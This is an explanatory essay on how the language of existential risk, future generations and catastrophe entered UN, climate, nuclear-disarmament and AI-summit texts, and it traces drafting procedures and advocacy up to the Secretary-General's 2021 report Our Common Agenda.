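# How catastrophic and existential risk language entered UN and multilateral texts

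## How UN and summit texts are written, and what the risk terms mean

An existential risk, in the academic sense, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Between 2015 and 2024 the phrase spread from philosophy papers and campaign writing into United Nations (UN) documents, along with two related ideas: that people alive today have duties to future generations, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Such language appeared in reports by the UN Secretary-General, who heads the organisation's staff, in the declarations of international AI summits, and in the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024.

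How much such a phrase reveals about governments' views depends on who had to agree to it and what the writer meant by it. An official can put it in a report with the consent of a few colleagues, whereas a sentence in the Pact had to be negotiated among 193 member states. Scholars and diplomats also mean rather different things by "existential".

### What the words mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later definitions derive from this one. It covers extinction and also survival in a permanently crippled state, for instance after a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It excludes any disaster from which humanity could recover, however terrible. Bostrom's examples of such disasters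 are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. The wider term, global catastrophic risk, includes these too, because it means a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover.

Even "extinction" needs a careful definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that the heat death of the universe will eventually make humanity extinct, so the catastrophe must be premature extinction.

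The more contentious word is "potential". Cremer and Kemp (2024), who want the field to question its founding assumptions, note in *Democratising Risk* that Bostrom's later typology counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. On that view, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. They suspect that few people would agree, though they grant that an unpopular view may still be correct, and they object to building one group's values into the definition of a risk that everyone faces. More recent definitions refer only to destroying humanity's long-term potential and leave open what that potential is, but Cremer and Kemp regard this as much the same idea stated more abstractly. UN texts often use "existential risk" loosely, for any very large threat,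 so the term's appearance in a UN document is weak reason to read any of these ideas into it.

Future generations are people who do not yet exist, as distinct from today's children and youth. Concern for them is much older than the study of existential risk. The UN Charter of 1945 already opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. Longtermism makes the stronger claim that improving the far future should be among people's most important moral aims today. Strong longtermism, as Cremer and Kemp describe it, holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the far future, even over large benefits to the living. The usual argument is based on multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. One low estimate is that ten million billion people could still be born if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, a tiny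 reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh saving millions of lives now. A government can endorse duties to future generations without accepting this argument.

In diplomacy, the meaning of "existential" usually depends on whose existence is threatened. When Israeli governments call an Iranian nuclear weapon an existential threat, they mean that it could end the state of Israel. Leaders of atoll countries such as Tuvalu use the word for sea-level rise because they fear losing their land and the way of life it supports, even if every inhabitant finds a home abroad. A speaker who calls nuclear war an existential threat to humanity means that it threatens the species. Only this last use comes close to the academic one, and only if we assume that nobody survives or that the survivors never rebuild. Bostrom has a separate label for the other cases, since a disaster that the world as a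 whole survives can still be a "local terminal risk" for a persecuted group. The ambiguity helps drafters because delegations with quite different fears can all accept the same adjective.

The UN uses "complex global shock" to mean a crisis that hits many countries and sectors at once, whether or not it threatens anyone's survival. The AI summits use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models.

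### What each kind of text commits governments to

Running from the weakest commitment to the strongest, the texts are these:

1. **Secretariat texts.** The Secretary-General or UN staff issue these reports and briefs, and governments have not negotiated them. Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann (2017), in *The GA Handbook*, a guide from the Swiss mission to the UN, put the General Assembly's requests for such reports at about 250 in an average session. A department writes the draft, consults member states and other UN bodies to the extent that the subject calls for it, and sends the result to the Secretary-General's office for clearance. If the Assembly later "takes note" of the report, it acknowledges receipt. The formula signals neither approval nor disapproval.

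2. **Reports by expert panels.** These speak for the panel's members, even where governments or the Secretary-General chose them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a partial exception, because governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. That ties them to an account of the science, though not to doing anything about it.

3. **Declarations by invited states.** The AI summits have produced several. The host picks the guests and usually leads the drafting, and the states that sign make a political promise that no court will enforce. States outside the room have promised nothing.

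4. **General Assembly resolutions.** Every member state has one vote. Apart from decisions about payments to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets, resolutions do not bind governments. *The Pact for the Future* (2024) is one of them: resolution 79/1, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024, and which also contains the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. Whatever its name suggests, the Pact is in law a recommendation. A resolution can, however, give the UN itself work to do, such as writing a report or setting up a new body.

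5. **Treaties.** These bind the states that ratify them.

Declarations, resolutions and treaties are negotiated texts, meaning that governments have agreed the wording. The order of the third and fourth entries is debatable, because a declaration by thirty willing states can be blunter than a resolution that had to suit everyone. But such a declaration is much weaker evidence of what the world's governments will accept.

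### From mandate to adoption

A big UN text starts with a mandate, usually an earlier General Assembly resolution to negotiate it. The Assembly's President, who serves for one year, then appoints one or more ambassadors to run the negotiation. Major texts normally have two, called co-facilitators, often one from a richer country and one from a poorer one. They chair the meetings and write each draft, so anyone who wants a phrase in the text has good reason to reach them early.

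The Declaration on Future Generations shows the stages. According to IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, the Assembly committed itself to the declaration in September 2023, and member states sent in their first inputs in February 2024. The co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Jamaica and the Netherlands, used these inputs to write a zero draft, the first full draft that governments see. They sent out the five-page text on 26 March, and governments had until 19 April to reply in writing. Three readings, meetings at which delegations work through the text, were then planned for 14 May, 10 June and 26 June. There would be a new draft before each, and a fourth reading in July if governments wanted one. In many negotiations, the later drafts are labelled Rev.1, Rev.2 and so on.

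Between readings the facilitators may circulate a compilation text, which uses square brackets to show the words each delegation wants to add, replace or delete. This is the most useful document for tracing a phrase, but much of the bargaining is not recorded this way. Ruder and colleagues explain that delegates distinguish "formal informals", which count as meetings of the Assembly, from "informal informals", which do not count and have no interpreters or meeting records. A word can therefore disappear between two drafts without any public document showing who objected.

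When the co-facilitators think they have a deal, they put the text under a silence procedure, which means the draft counts as agreed if no delegation objects by a set deadline. This gives ambassadors time to get approval from their capitals, but it also lets any one of them stop the process. IISD (2016) reported that in June 2016 a single member state broke silence on a resolution about how to review progress on the UN's development goals. Further talks failed to settle the matter, and the Assembly's President had to take it up with the parties himself. IISD's *UN bodies formalize silence procedure for decision making during pandemic* (2020) describes how the Assembly, unable to meet normally, agreed in March 2020 to take decisions by silence procedure, which it had previously used mainly to prepare them.

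In ordinary times the final step is a formal meeting, where states adopt the text without a vote unless one of them requests it. This kind of consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no state calls for a vote, and states with reservations can explain them for the record afterwards. A state that still wants changes can propose an amendment or ask for a separate vote on a paragraph. Opponents can respond with a no-action motion, which asks the Assembly to end debate on a proposal without deciding on its substance. Two delegations speak on each side, and a simple majority of those voting yes or no decides the motion.

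### Why contested words move, soften or vanish

A resolution opens with preambular paragraphs, which recall earlier resolutions and describe the context. The numbered operative paragraphs that follow contain the substance. They "request" action from the Secretary-General and "urge", "invite" or "encourage" member states to act. Pacts and long declarations have a similar opening, the chapeau, which frames the problem and usually commits nobody to action.

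Three features of UN negotiations make it harder to introduce an unfamiliar phrase. First, sponsors want consensus, partly because wording from a resolution adopted by consensus carries more weight in later negotiations than wording that went to a vote. This gives a single objecting delegation much more influence than its one vote, although a majority could still override it. Second, when delegations cannot agree on new wording, they often fall back on "agreed language", which the Assembly has adopted before. A new academic term has no such history, so its opponents can propose an older, blander phrase as a reasonable compromise. Third, if an operative paragraph would require spending outside the existing budget, the Assembly's budget committee has to consider it before adoption, which gives governments another reason to scrutinize it.

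The chapeau is the easiest place to put contested language, because a delegation that would never accept an instruction to act on existential risk may tolerate a passing mention of it. Qualifiers also make agreement easier. A sceptical government can accept "AI could pose an existential risk" more readily than "AI poses an existential risk", because the first asserts only a possibility. If neither device is enough, negotiators delete the phrase. No rule of procedure requires these compromises, and a sponsor with enough votes can refuse them, but the incentives mostly favour making them.

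The handbook by Ruder and colleagues illustrates the drafting process with an invented resolution on the promotion of chocolate. The draft supports promoting "Swiss" chocolate, but the European Union and the G-77, the main bloc of developing countries, object to the adjective, and the final text drops it. South Korea asks for "mental" well-being to be added alongside physical, and the final text includes it. The G-77 proposes an operative paragraph on the benefits to cocoa farmers, which Mexico supports, but it doesn't reach the final version. Liechtenstein proposes replacing a paragraph in the preamble with one about strengthening the Assembly, and the adopted text keeps both, since an extra paragraph in a preamble does no state any harm.

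### How experts and campaigners might change a text

Political science offers two accounts of how people outside government get their ideas into texts like these. Peter Haas set out the first in *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to the same policy goals. In his account, officials who face a technical problem do not know what their own country's interests are, so they turn to specialists, whose explanations of the problem shape what the officials come to want. If the specialists also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can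 last. The studies in the issue cover nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer, among other topics.

Haas cautions that experts' influence still depends on how power is distributed among states. G. John Ikenberry's study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, indicates that experts could agree only in areas removed from everyday politics. If something similar holds at the UN, researchers should have more success influencing Secretariat texts, which a handful of officials draft, than influencing the last weeks of a negotiation.

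Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists beyond Borders*, describe a different sort of group, the transnational advocacy network, which forms around principled ideas and values and gives citizens access to international politics and a voice in it. Its members, who include campaigners, foundations and sympathetic officials, need not claim special expertise. They work by persuasion, publicity and pressure. Keck and Sikkink also separate several degrees of success, from putting an issue on the agenda, through changing what states and international organisations say, to changing what states do. A new phrase in a UN declaration ranks fairly low on this scale.

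The two categories overlap in practice, since the same person can brief diplomats as an expert and sign open letters. Existential risk researchers also do not fit neatly into Haas's definition. Critics within the field, such as Cremer and Kemp, dispute its founding values, and researchers can agree that extinction would be terrible without sharing a tested account of what might cause it.

Similar wording alone is weak evidence that either kind of group changed a text. If a think tank publishes a phrase in January and a draft contains it in March, the drafter may have found it there, in an older UN document or in a newspaper. Under Haas's more demanding standard, the investigator has to establish who belonged to the community and what its members believed, trace what they did, show their effect on decision-makers at particular moments, identify the credible alternatives that their influence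 ruled out, and test other explanations. Haas also wants the investigator to compare places where the community was active with places where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity.

The best evidence that an advocate supplied a phrase in a UN text would be a dated submission that reached the co-facilitators before the phrase entered their draft, with wording that two people are unlikely to have chosen independently. A drafter's own account of the phrase's origin would also help a good deal. An advocate's account is weaker evidence, because advocates have an incentive to overstate their influence to donors. It would also be significant if the phrase appeared only in negotiations that the advocates worked on, and not in others on similar subjects from the same years.

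Crises make this test harder to apply. Haas expects officials to look for new advice when policies fail or unforeseen events occur. A pandemic can therefore be a rival explanation for new language about catastrophe, and also the reason officials began listening to people who had used that language for years. Separating the two requires evidence from before the crisis that shows whether experts had already proposed the words and whether officials had rejected them. A phrase that one delegation struck out during the negotiation, and that returned after advocates lobbied for it, is also much better evidence of influence than a phrase that nobody opposed.

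## Talk of human survival in development, climate and nuclear texts, 2015 to 2019

Governments had already agreed to much of the language of human survival that researchers might be credited with bringing into the UN. In June 1978, at its first special session on disarmament, the General Assembly declared by consensus that mankind faced "an unprecedented threat of self-extinction" and that existing nuclear arsenals were "more than sufficient to destroy all life on earth". Few later UN texts come closer to the academic meaning of existential risk, a term Bostrom defined 24 years later.

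The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, took a similar view in 1996, after the General Assembly asked it whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges wrote that the weapons have "the potential to destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". Even so, they could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake".

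### Future generations before 2015

The Charter's promise to "succeeding generations" was about war, but concern for future generations later developed mainly in environmental texts. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's 2013 report, *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations*, lists about thirty treaties and declarations that refer to future generations or a common heritage, starting with the whaling convention of 1946. The list includes an agreement on spent nuclear fuel but no treaty on nuclear weapons. Ban concedes that most references are in preambles and that no binding global treaty specifically commits states to protecting future generations.

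The most direct of the older texts is the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 1997. The oceanographer Jacques Cousteau had campaigned for a bill of rights for future generations, and experts who met in Tenerife in 1994 drafted a declaration of future generations' human rights. The title adopted in 1997 no longer mentioned rights, only the responsibilities of present generations.

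The preamble of the 1997 text warns that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". Article 3 asks present generations to strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", and Article 6 says that scientific and technological progress should not endanger the preservation of the human species. Governments therefore had a text that connected technology, extinction and duties to people not yet born. But it was only a recommendation from a specialised agency, and there is little sign that it changed what any government did. Drafters have mostly used it as a precedent. UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in Relation to Climate Change* (2017) recalls it at the start, and so do the principles on future generations that the United Nations later developed for its own agencies.

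### Ban Ki-moon's report of 2013

Ban's report grew out of a proposal for a UN high commissioner for future generations. Groups representing children and youth and a coalition called the Alliance for Future Generations made the proposal before the 2012 UN Conference on Sustainable Development in Rio de Janeiro. The zero draft of January 2012 included an offer to consider one, but in the final text governments agreed only to invite a report from the Secretary-General on "intergenerational solidarity".

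UN staff consulted outsiders before writing the report. The UN's economic and social department (UN DESA) held a two-hour meeting in May 2013 to inform it, which the department's *Expert Panel on Intergenerational Solidarity* (2013) summarises. According to IISD, the department's Nikhil Seth told the panel that basic questions remained open, including how to define future generations' needs and rights.

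The report distinguishes future generations from living children and grandchildren, and sets out the argument that people who do not exist cannot hold rights. It also presents the philosopher Derek Parfit's puzzle that different policies cause different people to be born, so no particular future person is better off because of the choice. In his more cautious practical conclusions, Ban recommends avoiding irreversible damage to ecosystems and preferring policies that help both present and future people. He insists that the poorest should not have to make sacrifices for humanity's long-term good. He also favours lower discount rates, the annual percentages by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate of 5.5 per cent, a loss a century away counts for less than a fiftieth of what it does at 1.4 per cent.

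Ban hardly mentions human extinction. He refers to the "survival of humankind" once, as a goal that all generations share, and his examples of long-term harm are mainly environmental. He mentions the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, a project of the Oxford Martin School, which also housed Bostrom's institute, but the footnotes cite no research on existential risk.

In the footnotes, Ban's staff wrote that their review of treaties had "greatly benefited" from research by Halina Ward and Peter Roderick for a paper advocating a high commissioner. Drafters of Secretariat texts rarely acknowledge that advocates supplied material. Ward and Roderick came from the sustainable development movement, and the text that credited them appeared eight years before Guterres put existential risk into *Our Common Agenda*.

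Ban offered governments four options: a high commissioner, a cheaper special envoy, a recurring item at the UN's annual forum on sustainable development, or better coordination among UN agencies. He suggested that the forum consider them in 2014, but little followed. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which lobbies the UN on behalf of future generations, attributes the lack of attention to the UN's workload, since governments were already developing the Sustainable Development Goals (SI 2022). The institute wrote this nine years later, while explaining why its own effort might do better. Its account is consistent with the dates, as governments had begun work on the goals five months before Ban's report appeared.

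The report suggests other reasons. A commissioner would have needed money. The national precedents were also discouraging, because Israel's parliament had disbanded its commission for future generations in 2007 and Hungary had merged its commissioner into a broader office in 2012. Governments could also easily ignore a recommendation that they "may wish to invite" a forum to consider some options.

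### The agreements of 2015

Governments concluded three large agreements in 2015, on development, disasters and climate. Macharia Kamau of Kenya and David Donoghue of Ireland were the co-facilitators for the first of these, the 2030 Agenda, which contains the 17 Sustainable Development Goals. Three passages in the UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015), the resolution that adopted it, sound existential:

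- Paragraph 14 warns of danger to the "survival of many societies" and to the natural systems that keep the planet habitable.
- Paragraph 50 calls the present generation possibly "the last to have a chance of saving the planet".
- Paragraph 53 puts the "future of humanity and of our planet" in our hands.

These passages are narrower in context. The warning in paragraph 14 directly follows sentences about rising seas, low-lying coasts and small islands, so "many societies" most naturally means those that climate change could displace. The other two passages belong to a closing call to action. None of the 169 targets that follow refers to human survival, and the only extinction they mention is that of threatened species.

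The Agenda does not mention nuclear weapons, and its one target on arms concerns illicit flows. It treats epidemics as a health problem, to be addressed through treatment and early warning. It presents technology almost entirely as a benefit that poor countries should receive more of, and does not mention AI. *GCRs mitigation*, an essay that proposes adding global catastrophic risks to the next set of goals, lists the existing targets that might reduce such risks. The list is generous enough to include homicide rates, but climate and environmental threats still dominate it, and four of the goals contribute nothing. These gaps are weak evidence that governments thought the missing risks unimportant, because the Agenda was a development plan in which they expressly left other problems to "other forums" (paragraph 58).

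The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction would have been a more natural place to address catastrophe. Governments adopted it in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015, four years after an earthquake and tsunami had devastated the region and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant. It covers "small-scale and large-scale, frequent and infrequent" disasters from natural and man-made hazards, as well as technological and biological ones. In principle, that could include an engineered pandemic or even a disaster that killed everyone. In the accompanying declaration, governments promised a safer world "for present and future generations".

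One of the framework's targets is to lower the average number of disaster deaths per 100,000 people in the decade to 2030, compared with 2005–2015. A country can meet that target through better flood warnings while its exposure to an unprecedented catastrophe grows, because an event that has never happened adds no deaths to the average.

Negotiators dropped conflict from the Sendai Framework to settle a dispute over wording. IISD's *Summary report, 14–18 March 2015* (2015) reports that developed countries generally wanted to list "conflict" among the underlying drivers of risk, while many developing countries wanted "foreign occupation". The co-chairs, Päivi Kairamo of Finland and Thani Thongphakdi of Thailand, proposed deleting both, and delegates accepted, though some warned that losing "conflict" would make the targets harder to meet. *The peace imperative for the Sendai Framework for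 Disaster Risk Reduction*, a study of the final text, confirms that it mentions neither conflict nor peace, and criticises it for avoiding the politics of disaster risk. In 2017 the General Assembly endorsed definitions that explicitly excluded armed conflict from human-made hazards, so the framework covers reactor accidents but not nuclear war. Governments kept that exclusion at least until the midterm review of 2023.

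The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted on 12 December 2015, deals most directly with irreversible harm. Its preamble calls climate change an "urgent threat" and mentions equity between generations. Article 8 lists events that may cause "irreversible and permanent loss and damage" as a subject for cooperation. The strongest language is in the accompanying conference decision, which describes climate change as an "urgent and potentially irreversible threat to human societies and the planet". Negotiators had already agreed on this wording at Cancún in 2010. It does not mention extinction, and a threat to human societies could mean anything from the loss of a few countries to a general collapse.

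None of the three agreements mentions AI. Governments had begun discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, but mainly as a problem for the laws of war. In October 2015, Georgia and a UN crime research institute held a side event at UN headquarters in New York, where Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. The event came too late to influence the development goals, which had been adopted a month earlier, and the Paris talks were too far advanced and too narrow in subject for it to affect them.

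### From humanitarian concern to a ban on nuclear weapons

The diplomatic phrase "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" is unusually easy to trace. In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told diplomats in Geneva that the debate about nuclear weapons should consider both military doctrine and the weapons' effects on people. Switzerland took up the argument the next month at the five-yearly review conference of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference's final document expresses "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The document needed consensus, and all five nuclear powers in the treaty accepted it.

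A coalition then built on that sentence. Sixteen states made a joint statement on humanitarian consequences in 2012, and a later version had 159 supporters by April 2015. The versions from 2013 onwards went further than the 2010 text, saying it was in the interest of "the very survival of humanity" that nuclear weapons never be used again, "under any circumstances". Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, refused to sign in April 2013 because of those last three words, but joined that October. Australia organised a rival statement without them. Neither country seems to have objected much to the reference to survival, probably because it did not rule out any particular policy.

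Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 at which scientists and relief agencies presented evidence on the effects of a nuclear detonation. After the last conference, in Vienna, Austria issued a pledge to work towards prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons, which more than 120 states eventually endorsed. Thani Thongphakdi, who had worked on the Sendai negotiations, chaired the 2016 working group that recommended negotiating a ban, and the General Assembly agreed to hold the talks. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided over the negotiating conference, which adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

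The treaty's preamble repeats the 2010 phrase almost unchanged. A later paragraph adds that the consequences of nuclear weapons "pose grave implications for human survival" and for the health of "current and future generations". That sentence brings the language of survival, from disarmament texts, and the language of future generations, from environmental texts, together in a binding treaty. The nuclear-armed states had expressed concern in 2010, when doing so created no new obligations, but they boycotted the talks once the same concern became the basis for a ban, and none has joined the treaty. Governments were still disputing nuclear wording in 2024, when they negotiated the Pact for the Future.

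Existential risk researchers played a minor part in this campaign. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, spoke at the Vienna conference about the probability of nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, organised a scientists' letter supporting the 2017 talks. Both became involved after the key phrase was already in use. The states named above did most of the diplomatic work, alongside the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a network of activist groups that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize.

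### How warming became an existential threat

The language of survival in climate texts came from countries that feared for their own existence. In 1987 Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, president of the Maldives, told the General Assembly that a two-metre rise in sea level would mean "the death of a nation". Small island and low-lying states formed a negotiating bloc, the Alliance of Small Island States, in 1990. Marcus Stephen, president of Nauru, told the Security Council in 2011 that neither nuclear proliferation nor terrorism had ever made an entire nation disappear, whereas climate change might. In September 2015 Pacific leaders meeting in Fiji adopted the Suva Declaration, which says that climate change is creating "existential threats to our very survival".

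At Paris three months later, the islands wanted a limit on warming of 1.5°C. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a coalition that came to include the European Union and the United States. The agreement aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C and calls for efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands also secured an article on loss and damage, but at American insistence the accompanying decision rules out using it as a basis for liability or compensation. Neither the agreement nor the decision uses the word "existential".

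António Guterres, who succeeded Ban in 2017, extended the claim from particular nations to the human species. In Vienna in May 2018, he called climate change an existential threat to "most life on the planet", and above all to humankind. In New York that September, he said, "We face a direct existential threat", and warned that without a change of course by 2020 the world might lose the chance to prevent runaway warming. He spoke on his own authority and went beyond the scientific assessments that governments had approved, which do not forecast human extinction. Both speeches came before the UN climate panel released its report on 1.5°C in October 2018, so publicity around that report cannot explain the phrase. He most likely took it from the islands, which had long used it, though he may also have picked it up from climate activists or the press.

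Governments later approved language nearly as strong. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific began campaigning for an International Court of Justice opinion on climate change. Vanuatu adopted the idea and led a drafting group of 18 states. In March 2023 the Assembly agreed by consensus to request the opinion, in a resolution that calls climate change a challenge of "civilizational proportions".

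The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion unanimously on 23 July 2025. After reviewing the science, the judges referred to "the urgent and existential threat posed by climate change". Near the end, they described the matter as "an existential problem of planetary proportions that imperils all forms of life". Both passages are in the reasoning. The word "existential" does not appear in the formal conclusions, which set out what states must do to prevent significant harm to the climate. The opinion itself does not bind governments, but it is an authoritative interpretation of laws that bind them.

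The court made no finding that humanity might die out or lose its potential, which is Bostrom's sense of existential risk, though the phrase "imperils all forms of life" sounds similar. It did hold that governments should take the interests of people not yet born into account when making policies that affect the climate. The judges also addressed the islands' original fear, that rising seas could end them as states. They concluded that once a state exists, losing one of its constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood", which suggests that a country could lose its territory to the sea and still exist in law.

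## How existential risk came into the Secretary-General's report Our Common Agenda, 2018 to 2021

By 2018, UN bodies had been warning about nuclear extinction for decades and Guterres had begun to describe global warming in similar terms, but diplomats still dealt with each danger in its own forum. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in December 2020 that the UN already engaged a good deal with individual risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, but less with "existential risk as a whole".

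Nine months later Guterres partly filled the gap with *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his plan for the UN's next 25 years, which treated existential risks as a class of dangers that the UN should define, monitor and prepare for. Ban's 2013 report had contained nothing similar. *Our Common Agenda* is a Secretariat text, so governments had not agreed to its wording, but the negotiations that produced the Pact for the Future started from many of its proposals.

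### The research groups' first UN contacts

Three groups besides Ord's institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005, dealt with the UN in these years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had supported the nuclear ban talks, works mainly on AI. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, publishes surveys of catastrophic risks.

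The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) presented COVID-19 as a clear argument for more global cooperation against catastrophe. One of its contributors was Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and someone of that rank can get access to UN officials in New York. However, nobody quoted in the accounts of the drafting discussed below mentions the foundation.

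CSER's contacts were mostly in Geneva. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance says it worked with CSER's Clarissa Rios Rojas on workshops for more than 30 researchers and policy specialists in disarmament and disaster risk. In the summer of 2021, her colleague Lalitha Sundaram gave a talk on catastrophic biological risks alongside an expert meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. The officials at these events dealt with weapons and disasters, and *Our Common Agenda* came from the Secretary-General's office in New York, so the Geneva work is unlikely to have shaped the report's wording directly.

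The Future of Life Institute (FLI) got closer to the Secretary-General's office through a process on digital technology. In July 2018 Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. The panel reported in 2019, and the UN then asked groups of governments, agencies and outside organisations to "champion" its recommendations. FLI says in *Global AI governance at the UN* that the UN invited it to co-champion the work on AI. Its partners were Finland, France, UNESCO, the UN's data laboratory Global Pulse and the office of Guterres's special adviser on the follow-up to the panel. Together they recommended an advisory body on AI with members from inside and outside government.

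The claim is probably true, although most of the evidence for it comes from FLI. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the AI section in Guterres's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, lists the same three tasks for the advisory body as FLI, in the same words. This match is limited support because FLI could have copied the list from the UN when it later described the project, and the summary doesn't name any of the champions.

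The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) is better evidence. It contains a letter to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in which the institute calls itself the Roadmap's "civil society champion for AI". Gill would have known if this was false, because he had helped to run the panel's secretariat.

The proposal's three tasks were to build countries' capacity to develop and use AI, to include more of them in global discussions, and to apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals. Despite FLI's position, the proposal did not warn of catastrophe. The one-page summary comes closest to FLI's main concern with the word "safe", in a list that also includes "trustworthy" and "sustainable". The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was formed three years later, in October 2023, according to its report *Governing AI for Humanity*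 (2024), which traces the body's origin to the Roadmap.

### Ord's essays for the Human Development Report

Existential risk in its academic sense appeared in a UN publication before Guterres's report. The UN Development Programme's flagship publication, the *Human Development Report 2020* (2020), argues that human activity has become a dominant force shaping the planet, and presents COVID-19 as a glimpse of what may follow. It includes *Existential risks to humanity* (Ord, 2020), a few signed pages about existential risk and protecting humanity's long-term potential. Ord said that he had often consulted these reports while working on global poverty, and that he hoped to "start up a conversation" between the two subjects.

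The signed essay expresses only its author's views, so it commits the UN to even less than a Secretariat text does. But it presented the concept to UN staff under its academic name. It also came out while Guterres was consulting outsiders for *Our Common Agenda*, so the drafters could have read it in time, though nobody has said publicly that they did.

Ord's second essay, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022), appeared in the next report in the series, a year too late to affect Guterres's text. In a passage that the blog post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* reprints, he contrasts natural risks, which humanity has survived for 3,000 centuries, with man-made risks, which he considers far more probable and still rising. The invitation to write again suggests that UNDP's editors had found the first essay useful.

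### The Millennium Project's letter

Futurists, who study long-term trends and scenarios, also appealed directly to the Secretary-General. On 1 March 2021 the Millennium Project, a think tank with branches in many countries, and several futurist associations held a 24-hour online discussion with about a thousand participants. The discussion led to an open letter to Guterres, which the Millennium Project published on 1 June in *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021). The signatories wanted a UN Office on Strategic Threats to identify and monitor long-term threats to human survival and coordinate research on them.

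They asked Guterres only to support a General Assembly resolution ordering a study of whether such an office was feasible. By September they had added that the UN could create the office by reallocating resources, without straining its budget.

In a memo accompanying the letter, the Millennium Project distinguishes dangerous trends from threats of extinction. Water shortages, the concentration of wealth and ethnic violence are in the first group. The second includes:

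- nuclear escalation, uncontrollable pandemics and catastrophic warming
- an individual who builds a weapon of mass destruction, most likely with synthetic biology
- loss of control over future forms of AI
- asteroids, a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field and gamma-ray bursts
- malicious nanotechnology and an accident at a particle accelerator.

This is close to Bostrom's distinction between existential and recoverable disasters, although it leaves out a future in which people survive but can never rebuild. The list is uneven in quality, since it includes accelerator accidents, which physicists who have studied them consider a negligible danger. The memo also does not estimate how likely any of the threats are.

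The Millennium Project's *Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2021) lists about 200 supporters, mainly futurists, consultants and academics. They include Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Three of the supporters, Shahar Avin, SJ Beard and Rios Rojas, worked at CSER. The networks of futurists and existential risk researchers therefore overlapped, though most of the supporters had no obvious connection to Oxford or Cambridge.

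The letter is unlikely to have influenced Guterres's report. In *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022), Jerome Glenn, the head of The Millennium Project, says the letter reached Guterres on 2 September 2021, eight days before *Our Common Agenda* came out. Someone in Guterres's office might have seen the June version online, but Glenn doesn't claim this. He quotes a paragraph on existential risks from the report and concludes that the "thrust" of the proposal is now in it. This overstates the similarity, since Guterres didn't propose the office the letter called for. The letter did get Glenn a meeting with Ayaka Suzuki, who directed strategic planning in Guterres's office.

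### How Guterres's office prepared the report

Governments requested *Our Common Agenda* in September 2020. In a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, they asked Guterres to report within a year on how to advance "our common agenda" and respond to "current and future challenges". They also made 12 commitments, one of which was to prepare for future crises, not only health crises. This gave Guterres's staff good grounds to include a chapter on major risks, regardless of what researchers advised.

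Guterres describes the consultations in an annex. He wrote to all the UN's ambassadors on 8 October 2020 to ask for their views, and met them that December and again in July 2021. The UN Foundation, an American charity that supports the UN, held breakfast discussions on the 12 commitments and hosted a group of young fellows who wrote a companion report. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, ran an online exercise that drew more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants in 147 countries. Guterres also invited "thought leaders" and groups of experts to send papers or speak to diplomats, but he doesn't name them in the annex or identify who proposed what.

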